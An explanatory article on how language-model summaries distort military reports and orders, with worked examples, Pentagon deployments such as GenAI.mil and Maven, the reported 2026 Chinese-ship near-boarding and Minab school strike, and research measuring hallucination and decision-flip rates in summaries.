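# Distortion when AI summarizes and relays information in military command chains

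## How reports and orders travel, and where language models now sit

In a military chain of command, observations from patrols and sensors travel up as reports, and decisions travel down as orders. Each level of command, or echelon (a battalion, a brigade, a theater headquarters), rewrites what it receives for a reader who has a wider area to consider and less time. Since late 2024, staff on classified US networks have been able to do some of this rewriting with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text in response to a prompt.

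Distortion is any change in meaning between a source text and the version a later reader receives, even if the later version contains no false statement. People also distort reports, and did so long before computers. The open questions are how LLMs distort them, how often, and whether anyone notices before acting. Much of the measurement comes from finance, science and medicine, so whether it applies to military work has to be argued case by case.

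### One observation, up and down

In an invented example, an infantry patrol looks across a river at 05:40. The patrol leader radios, "Three, maybe four tracked vehicles by the northern ford. One could be a bridge-layer, hard to tell in this mist. Farmer says they came in last night." The table shows how that message travels up to a brigade commander and how the resulting order travels back down.

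| Step | Text that leaves the step | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion log | "Size: 4. Equipment: tracked, 1 possible bridge-layer. Remarks: arrived last night per local." | Reformatted. The form has no box for mist, and the size box takes one number. |
| Analyst's report | "Four tracked vehicles, probably including a bridge-layer, moved to the northern ford overnight." | Selected and restated. The farmer is gone; "possible" is now "probably". |
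| Brigade summary | "Enemy bridging equipment moved up to northern ford overnight." | Selected from sixty reports and shortened. |
| Commander's briefing | "Enemy preparing to cross at northern ford." | Restated. An observation is now an intention. |
| Brigade order | "Be prepared to block northern ford. Reserve commits once bridging equipment is confirmed." | The commander's spoken decision, reformatted. |
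| Battalion order | "Block northern ford by 2200. Reserve on call." | Shortened and restated. The condition is gone. |
| Company briefing | "We're blocking the ford tonight, and the reserve is behind us." | Restated aloud. |

Each row is a hop, a step where a person or model rewrites a text and passes it on. Nobody in the example invents anything, and every change saves the next reader a few seconds. The changes mostly remove hedges (words such as "maybe" or "could be" that weaken a claim) and provenance (the record of who or what produced each statement). By the third row, a reader can't tell that one farmer is the only source for the overnight move. The commander's sensible condition about confirmation also comes too late, because the brigade's own summary already reads like a confirmation.

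Real chains have more branches. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* relays the journalist Shashank Joshi's description of the targeting process at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff turns the plan into tasking orders for air units. Each handover could introduce discrepancies between one document and the next.

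An LLM could do the work in any row of the table. It could fill in the log from a radio transcript, draft the analyst's paragraph, summarize sixty reports in a page, or put the commander's spoken decision into order format.

### How a model writes a summary

An extractive summarizer scores the sentences in a document and copies out the highest-scoring ones. It would either keep the sentence "One could be a bridge-layer, hard to tell in this mist" from the patrol's message word for word or leave it out. It can mislead by omission, but every sentence in its output comes from the source, where a reader can find it with a text search.

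LLMs ordinarily summarize abstractively, which means they generate new sentences. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that it computes from the source, the prompt and whatever it has written so far. If *x* is the source plus the prompt, and the summary *y* consists of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole summary is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

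No term in that product measures whether the source supports the sentence. The source affects the probabilities, usually strongly, which is why a summary can be accurate. But the text the model was trained on affects them too, and in ordinary military prose about bridge-layers and riverbanks, "preparing to cross" is a very likely next phrase. Later rounds of training reward answers that graders prefer, which makes supported sentences more probable but doesn't add a step that compares the summary with the source.

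The same process makes the text fluent, so an unsupported claim (often called a hallucination) reads as smoothly as a sound one. A tired lieutenant who has misunderstood a report will often write a muddled sentence about it, which gives the reader a useful warning, but LLM output seldom includes such a warning.

One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. When it launched its AI portal, the War Department (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, said that this technique and a link to Google Search make outputs reliable and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination. The release gives no figure for the reduction. Retrieval improves the prompt, but the model still generates its output in the same way. Google Search is also little help with patrol reports, because they aren't on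 the web.

There is some direct but thin evidence that LLMs handle military documents well. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report. It performed well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats, and they concluded that armed forces could adopt LLM summarization directly. They also found that Copilot's suggestions about which documents to summarize changed from one day to the next for no apparent reason, and called this inconsistency a major concern. The Copilot they tested ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old. They judged the summaries only in general terms, without counting errors or omissions, so the study shows that LLMs suit the task but not how often they drop expressions of uncertainty.

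Checking for missing hedges means comparing a summary with its source, which tests the summary's fidelity but not whether it is true. Fidelity is how far a summary or relayed text supports the same conclusions and decisions as its source. If the farmer was wrong and the vehicles had stood in the treeline for a week, "A farmer says they arrived last night" is a faithful summary of a false statement, and the comparison will always pass it. "The vehicles have been there for days" would be true but unfaithful, since nothing in the message supports it, and the comparison can catch that. Fidelity also requires more than sentence-by-sentence accuracy, because a summary made up entirely of correct statements can still lead a commander to a decision that the full report would not have supported.

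### What the Pentagon has deployed

US forces use LLMs in two main settings. GenAI.mil is a portal for the whole workforce and handles sensitive but unclassified material. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir, is a platform for intelligence, targeting and command that runs on classified networks.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal opened on December 9, 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. An official quoted in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) recommended Gemini for search and ChatGPT for text.

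The portal grew quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). In late September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a new high. These are the department's own numbers, and some are running totals while the latest covers a single week. They are still better than the figure from the vendor OpenAI, whose *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform in February as "used by 3 million" people, roughly the number the Pentagon meant to give access.

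User counts don't show what people do with the tool. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, covered one use in June. An unnamed official quoted in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, turns away any staff product whose writer hasn't "run it through AI at least once", which makes an LLM hop compulsory in that office. Another official told Vincent that the tools on government systems lag far behind commercial ones, and complained of being unable to build agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) on GenAI.mil. That complaint seems inconsistent with the department's claim, four months earlier, that its people had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents.

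Maven matters more to the chain in the table. All US combatant commands use it, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Much of Maven is computer vision, which labels objects in satellite and drone imagery. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, also lists several LLM tools. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio supplies interactive assistants, and an LLM-powered policy library is used for deciding which intelligence products allies may receive. These vendor descriptions establish that the functions exist but are little evidence of how often a staff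 relies on them. The estimate of 80,000 Maven users is also uncertain, because CSIS started from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applied Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

Until this year the LLM inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir began bringing to classified networks in November 2024. According to Defense One, Joshi said that Claude did not recommend targets directly but helped synchronize Maven's other modules, rather like a sophisticated interface. CSIS, citing Katrina Manson's book on the program, reports that a former Maven technology chief described a larger role for LLMs, including helping to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Even in the smaller role, an LLM puts other modules' output into words, and the wording can shift at that step.

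Claude's removal followed a contract dispute. Anthropic refused terms that would have let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk on February 27, 2026. The military was then using Claude in operations against Iran, and Stanley said that even starting to replace it would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A district judge ruled against the designation in August. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

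The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story published in Spanish by Prensa Libre. The exact date is disputed. Michael had told reporters on September 10 that Maven's share of the work moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, as relayed by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, said Claude was still supporting operations against Iran until early October. Both accounts can be true only if the later use ran through a system other than Maven.

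Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Users first notice how fast a model is and whether they like it, but neither measures how faithfully it relays information.

The replacements come from a wider set of suppliers. On May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that will provide AI on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The first stated purpose is to "streamline data synthesis", which covers most of the uses in the upper rows of the table. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth that the department had told neither Congress nor the public how it uses these tools. Warren (2026) also asked what testing it does to compare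 the accuracy of different companies' models on a given task. That question is central to the study of distortion, and a change of model makes it more pressing, because whatever a staff had learned about how Claude tends to summarize may not apply to its successors.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. According to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*, NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations, and Britain announced a partnership with Palantir on decision-making and targeting that September. Both deals concern platforms, and neither shows that NATO or British staff use an LLM to summarize reports.

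### The case for using them

The main argument for these tools is that armed forces collect far more than their staffs can look at, and a slightly distorted summary is better than a report nobody opens. CSIS gives the best-known figures. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and no one reviewed the footage. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000.

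Shrinking staffs add to the pressure. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Pentagon official Jacob Glassman as saying that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a deferred resignation program. He presented GenAI.mil as part of the solution.

The problem is real, but most of these figures aren't about text. The 85 years are time spent looking at pictures, where software counts vehicles and a person can check the count at a glance. Cukor's 97 percent was spent fetching and joining data, which better databases and search can reduce without rewriting any text. The 20-person cell worked before Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The only figure tied to LLMs is again a measure of speed. An anonymous official in Manson's book credited them with a fivefold gain in how fast targeting was done.

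A similar argument can be made for summarizing text, since an officer with twenty minutes cannot read sixty reports closely. But a staff that adopts summaries because it has no time to read the sources also has no time to check the summaries against them. The brigade officer would need to open the one report from the ford, and the summary's phrase "enemy bridging equipment moved up" gives no reason to pick that report out from the other fifty-nine.

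## Two failures reported from the 2026 war with Iran

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the case on September 18 in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The fault reported in the February strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is old data, and the public evidence doesn't establish that an LLM was involved, though members of Congress have since paired the two cases as if the same thing had gone wrong in both.

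### The report about the Chinese ship

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for US special operations forces in that region. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

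Four people told CNN that the military then made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other person, said that aircraft were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage. Officials looked into the report only just before the operation, and discovered that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is that person's judgment of what a boarding would have led to.

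It isn't clear what kind of mistake the chatbot made about the cargo. It may have claimed there were nuclear components when nothing in the manifest or the intercepts suggested them. It may also have connected two true but unrelated facts. For instance, a manifest could list vacuum pumps, which are used both to enrich uranium and to package food, and an intercept could mention the same shipping company in another context. Or an intercept may have been wrong, and the chatbot may have relayed it accurately. "Entirely false" means that the report didn't match the real cargo, but it could still have matched the intelligence it was based on.

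The formatting step may have preserved the chatbot's claim exactly. If both the chatbot's answer and the finished report contained "nuclear components", comparing them would have revealed no error. But Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers have good reason to treat that format as a sign that someone has weighed the sources. The report probably also obscured where the claim came from. Officials learned of AI's part only when they examined the report closely, so it presumably had no prominent label identifying a chatbot as the source of the claim about the cargo.

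As the claim circulated, it probably reached planners who had never seen the chatbot's answer. The analyst's command covers the Pacific, but the ship was in the Middle East, so some of the people planning the boarding probably worked for other headquarters. They could have asked for the underlying intelligence before they began to plan, but CNN found that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

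Human review arguably worked, since nobody boarded the ship. But officials checked the report only after aircraft had taken off, and what prompted them is unknown. They found the error once they looked at the underlying intelligence, which suggests that the evidence against the report had been available all along. A plan to board a Chinese ship also attracts far more scrutiny than most claims in reports, so an equally wrong claim about a fuel depot might never have been checked.

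Much of the case remains unknown:

- **The model.** Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, points out that CNN's story didn't name the chatbot or establish whether it was a commercial or a government product. Claude's use in operations against Iran doesn't settle which model the analyst consulted.
- **The prompt.** "What is this ship carrying?" and "Could this cargo be meant for a nuclear weapons program?" invite different answers. Without the prompt and the documents, no outsider can rerun the query to see whether the error recurs.
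- **The hedges.** The chatbot may have written "possibly", and the formatting step or the analyst may have removed it. It may equally have stated the claim flatly from the start.
- **The cargo.** CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. AFP's account, in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), adds that its destination is also unknown.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command had no immediate comment for AFP. The account therefore rests on anonymous sources who spoke to one news organization, though several of them agree on the main events.

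CNN's story also changed as other writers relayed it. CNN reported that officials looked into an analyst's report and found that AI had helped to write it. Within a day, The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credited the discovery to an analyst. The Straits Times ran AFP's text, which correctly blamed the chatbot, under a summary line that blamed the analyst. A newsletter by Aaron Parnas, which Sommer (2026) reposted, turned the planned boarding into a "military strike on a Chinese ship". In late October, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) said the military had misidentified the ship, where CNN had said the cargo. Presumably people wrote all of these, working from a clear text and in no danger. Four picked examples give no error rate, but they show why counts of LLM distortion mean little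 without a human comparison.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. At least 123 children died, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all, while Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175. President Trump at first tried to blame Iran.

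The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published the investigation as of October 23, so what the public knows of its results comes from officials talking to reporters.

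Those accounts agree that the data was outdated. According to Gizmodo, preliminary findings obtained by the New York Times pointed to old targeting information and to a nearby Iranian base as the intended target. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* relays CNN's report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still tagged the school as a military site. In June Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed years before the war that the site had changed and had recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military picks targets. Шафирко (2026) describes this in detail in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*. That article comes from Russian state media, which has its own reasons to dwell on an American mistake, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to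 pick thousands of targets* also reports the missed note.

AI's role is less settled. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays all four causes but mentions only AI in its headline. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike.

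A recommendation from Maven may not have come from a language model, since the LLM is only one part of the platform. The old entry could have reached a list of targets through ordinary database queries, without the LLM. Or Claude, Maven's LLM at the time, could have pulled the entry into a briefing or answered a planner's question about it. The reported findings do not cover what Claude did with this target, if anything. David Petraeus, the retired general in EconoTimes' headline, believes that a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, the software may have contributed to the error, since the person who approved the strike may have relied on the same outdated record.

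Stale data and distorted summaries need different checks. Suppose a database entry reads "Military compound. Last imagery: 2014." A summary that repeats the entry is faithful to it even if the compound became a school in 2016. To catch the error, someone has to check the entry against other evidence, such as a new satellite picture or the note in the unconnected tool. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by checking the underlying intelligence, but the same check at Minab would have led a planner to the official database, which contained the error.

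The two faults can also combine. If an LLM shortens that entry to "Military compound", it removes the date, which was the reader's only warning that the entry was out of date. Nobody has reported that this happened at Minab, but a summarizer could realistically make stale data more dangerous this way.

There may have been too few people to catch the error by other means. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Shanahan also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely fill such jobs in 2017. By his account, the shortage of people who check targets predates LLMs, though the new tools make it easier to tolerate.

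### What Congress asked for

*Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (Kalaycı, 2026) reported on September 19, a day after CNN's story, that senior Democratic senators wanted an investigation. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the top Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defense spending panels, had written to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In the letter, which *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) quotes at length, they asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to both cases and to find out whether there had been other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that were not yet public.

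The senators described the individual cases carefully, citing "public reports" of outdated data at Minab and a "potential AI-hallucination" behind the ship report. They were less careful when they referred to reports that AI targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs". They named only two cases, and in the ship case an analyst had consulted a chatbot, which most people would not call a targeting platform. They also wanted standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard has ever achieved that for human errors, so a maximum error rate would be a more useful target.

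IANS reports no reply from Hegseth or Clayton. On October 29 Wilkinson covered another letter, sent to Trump by the House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. The article did not mention a reply to the senators or an inspector general's investigation. Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed briefing by November 11 on the president's own use of chatbots, the retention of records, and past incidents. They also raised the possibility that the military had killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". The "if" in their sentence is necessary because the reported findings on Minab concern a targeting platform and a database, not a chatbot.

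Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The added AI could help prevent similar errors, since software that compares old database entries with recent imagery could flag changed buildings far faster than a short-handed staff. It would have helped less with the Chinese ship, because satellites can't see into a cargo hold.

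### What two cases can show about frequency

Of the two cases, only the ship report provides useful evidence about distortion by LLMs. It shows that a chatbot's false claim can pass through a standard format and a chain of readers until aircraft take off, so existing review does not always stop such errors early. A single case provides almost no evidence about how often they occur.

Suppose that staffs produce *N* reports with AI help, that a share *p* of them contain a serious error, and that each such error has a chance *d* of becoming public. The expected number of public cases, *K*, is then

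$$K = N \times p \times d$$

If there were 100,000 reports (an invented figure) and every serious error became public, one public case would fit an error rate of 1 in 100,000. If only one in a hundred serious errors became public, it would fit a rate of 1 in 1,000. Nobody outside the government knows *N* or *d*, and perhaps nobody inside knows *N* either, since organizations use different systems under different safety procedures. Routine errors probably seldom become public. Even a dramatic error, known to at least four people willing to talk, didn't reach the press until September. According to the Parnas newsletter, a source told CNN that this kind of hallucination was not an isolated incident in the intelligence community. That is a reason to look for more cases, but the remark is anonymous and third-hand, and it doesn't include a number.

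There is also no baseline for how often human analysts make such errors without LLMs. They made them before LLMs existed. In 1993 US officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search of the ship in Saudi Arabia found none. To learn whether LLMs make such reports more common, investigators would need the prompts, answers and source documents behind a large sample of reports, including those that caused no trouble. That material may not exist. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives advises agencies to keep records of AI use that they rely on in making decisions, but lets each agency judge when a chatbot query meets that standard.

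## What one summary drops, adds and overstates

Researchers who test LLMs on company filings and medical papers have the prompts and source documents, which outsiders looking into the ship report lack. They have counted errors in thousands of summaries. The error rates they report range from about 3 percent to over 90 percent, largely because they count different things.

### Five errors in one patrol report

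In another invented example, a patrol comes back from a village and files this:

> Crossed the east bridge at 14:10 with two light trucks, at walking pace. Two men watched from the far bank and left on a motorcycle. Shopkeeper told us that fuel deliveries have doubled this week and that she expects a big wedding crowd on Saturday. Saw a wire running into the culvert north of the village but did not follow it. Found an empty mortar pit half a kilometer south, with old leaves in it. Knocked on six doors. People at two told us to leave.

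An LLM shortens it to this:

> The east bridge is open to military vehicles. Two enemy scouts observed the patrol and withdrew to a mortar position south of the village. Fuel deliveries have doubled. Residents are hostile.

| Error | In the summary | In the patrol's report |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | "enemy scouts" | Two men, whom nobody identified |
| Merged claim | The men "withdrew to a mortar position" | They left in an unstated direction; the patrol found the pit separately |
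| Omitted fact | Nothing | A wire in a culvert |
| Lost context | "Fuel deliveries have doubled" | A wedding on Saturday would explain the fuel |
| Widened scope | "open to military vehicles"; "Residents are hostile" | Two light trucks at walking pace; two households out of six |

Omitting the wire is probably the most dangerous error, since the wire could lead to a bomb, but it doesn't make any sentence in the summary false. The summary also omits the wedding, which has no military interest of its own but explains the fuel. Without it, a reader might take the fuel as a sign that someone is about to move a lot of vehicles. This is lost context, an omission that changes the meaning of something the summary keeps.

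Merged claims are hard to catch because each half matches the report, which does contain two men and a mortar pit. Asking the model again may not help. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) grouped repeated answers to the same prompts by meaning. One test set consisted of synthetic financial texts full of easily confused names. In 99 percent of the cases where a model hallucinated on those texts, all its answers fell into a single group. The grouping software measured only rough similarity, so it may have missed some swapped names. Still, if an officer repeats a question and gets the same answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

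### How often summaries contain unsupported claims

The software company Vectara maintains a public leaderboard for the first kind of error. Vectara has each LLM summarize more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. It prompts the LLM to use only the information in the text, infer nothing, and stay under a fifth of the original length. A second model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

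When Vectara relaunched the leaderboard with harder articles in late 2025, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with hallucinations in 3.3 percent of its summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, then brand new and much better at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6 percent. One possible explanation is that reasoning models draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids. A clever reader would infer "enemy scouts" in the same way from two men who watch a patrol and leave. These rates are a year old and the leading labs have since replaced all of those models, so they are only a rough guide to what commercial users would see now. They may be closer to the rates on government systems, if the official who complained that those systems lag far behind was right.

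Vectara's figure is the share of summaries that contain any unsupported content, so a summary with one unsupported phrase counts the same as one that is mostly invented. If a staff summarized sixty reports separately, about two summaries would contain something unsupported at a rate of 3.3 percent, and about six would at 10 percent. Longer and more complex articles produced higher rates. The score comes from an automated detector that Vectara sells, and the detector makes mistakes.

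*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by university researchers and Vectara staff, reports that LLMs frequently add unsupported information or contradict the source even when the source is in the prompt. This finding undercuts the War Department's assurance that retrieval makes its portal's outputs reliable.

The bigger limitation is that the leaderboard counts only what a summary adds. Here is another summary of the same patrol:

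> The patrol crossed the east bridge with two light trucks. Fuel deliveries to the village have doubled this week. There is a mortar pit half a kilometer to the south. People at two houses told the patrol to leave.

Every sentence in the summary is true, so a perfect detector would pass it, and an LLM could score zero on the leaderboard while still producing summaries like it. A company commander could reasonably conclude from this one that the enemy is preparing something in the village. If the summary had included the wedding and the old leaves, the same commander might have concluded very little, except that an engineer should look at the culvert.

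### Measuring whether the decision changes

Catching that kind of failure requires comparing decisions instead of sentences. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this for financial documents in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They define a summary's information fidelity as how closely the beliefs it produces in a decision-maker match those the full source produces.

Their decision-maker is itself an LLM, which they call a decision model. Given a text, the decision model *E* divides a probability of 1 among a fixed set of options *V*. Because its answers vary a little from run to run, Lee and colleagues average *R* runs (three in their study) on the source *s* and on the compressed text *c*:

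$$p_s = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} E^{(r)}(s), \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} E^{(r)}(c)$$

The option with the highest average probability is the decision, written $\hat{v}_s$ for the source and $\hat{v}_c$ for the summary. If the two differ, the summary has caused a decision flip. Over *N* documents, the flip rate is the share for which that happens:

$$\text{Flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of documents where } \hat{v}_c \text{ differs from } \hat{v}_s}{N}$$

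A second measure, total variation distance (TVD), captures how much probability has moved between options, whether or not the decision changed:

$$d_{TV}(p_c, p_s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v \in V} \left|p_c(v) - p_s(v)\right|$$

It runs from 0, for identical beliefs, to 1, for beliefs with no overlap. The factor of one half corrects for double counting, since any probability lost by one option is gained by another.

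Suppose an intelligence officer must judge whether each of four villages is hostile, unclear or friendly. The invented numbers below are the probabilities of those three judgments, in that order. Village A is the one with the wedding.

| Village | From the full report | From the summary | TVD | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.10 | No |
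| C | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes |
| D | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.35 | No |

For village A, the three probabilities change by 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, and half of their sum gives a TVD of 0.45. The flip rate is two out of four, or 50 percent, and the mean TVD is about 0.24.

Villages C and D show why we need to measure both the change in the officer's beliefs and the change in the decision. The summary of C barely changed the officer's beliefs, but the case was so close that even this small shift changed the decision. The summary of D seriously distorted the officer's beliefs without changing the decision, but a second weak report could now change it. Neither measure depends on whether village A really is hostile.

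### What twenty bullet points did to company reports

Lee and colleagues used an LLM, GPT-5.4 mini, to summarize documents from S&P 100 companies, which are among the largest in the United States. The documents covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They included 300 passages from quarterly filings in which managers explain their results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where managers present those results to investors. Each summary had exactly 20 bullet points and was a little over 4 percent of the original length.

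Two small decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then estimated from each text whether, over the next quarter, the company's shares would fall by more than 5 percent, rise by more than 5 percent, or end up in between. Lee and colleagues also ran the decision models on the full documents a second time. Any changes in decision between the two runs are noise, so they provide a baseline for comparison.

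| | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flips when the full text is run again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Flips after compression to 20 bullets | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Mean TVD when the full text is run again | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Mean TVD after compression | 0.153 | 0.128 |

So nearly a third of the filings led to a different decision once an LLM had summarized them, more than four times the noise rate. On a subset of 150 documents, longer summaries of up to 40 bullets shifted beliefs less, but decisions still changed at well above the noise rate. Rewriting wasn't the only cause, because two programs that shorten a text only by deleting its less informative words changed between 41 and 60 percent of decisions.

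The most likely explanation is lost context. Lee and colleagues used an LLM to split the filings into single facts and label each as headline, boilerplate or context, meaning a fact that changes how a headline should be read, such as a comparison with last year or a warning that a gain won't recur. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but 9 percent of those in the summaries. Summaries of the earnings calls, which were shorter, kept most of the context.

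To test whether the missing context caused the flips, Lee and colleagues added the dropped context facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. This restored the original decision in 37 percent of the flipped filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16 to 19 percent, so the extra length explains only part of the recovery. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, at 33 percent against 19 to 27 percent.

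That is good evidence that context matters, but it has two limitations. The labeling prompt asked whether the decision model would interpret a headline differently without the fact, so the facts labeled "context" were already selected for their likely influence. Also, most flips did not reverse when the context was restored, and some of those may have come from omitted headline facts, which the test did not restore as a separate group.

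The instructions probably also made things worse. The compression prompt required exactly one fact per bullet and only the 20 most material facts. Under that rule, a caveat needs a separate bullet from the claim it qualifies, so it will usually be left out. When Lee and colleagues instead asked for points with the comparisons and caveats that give them meaning, flips on filings fell to 21.2 percent in the same number of bullets. Their fuller repair procedure, which checks rival summaries against the source, reduced flips slightly further. Military briefing slides often follow the one-fact-per-bullet rule too.

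In one example, Lockheed Martin's managers said on an earnings call that the opportunity from Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defense system, was fluid and couldn't yet be quantified. They also warned that they couldn't rule out more charges on older programs. GPT-5.4 mini's summary left out the warning and included the line "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside." Gemini's forecast was neutral when it was given the full transcript but optimistic when it was given this summary. With DeepSeek's summary, which kept both qualifications, the forecast stayed neutral.

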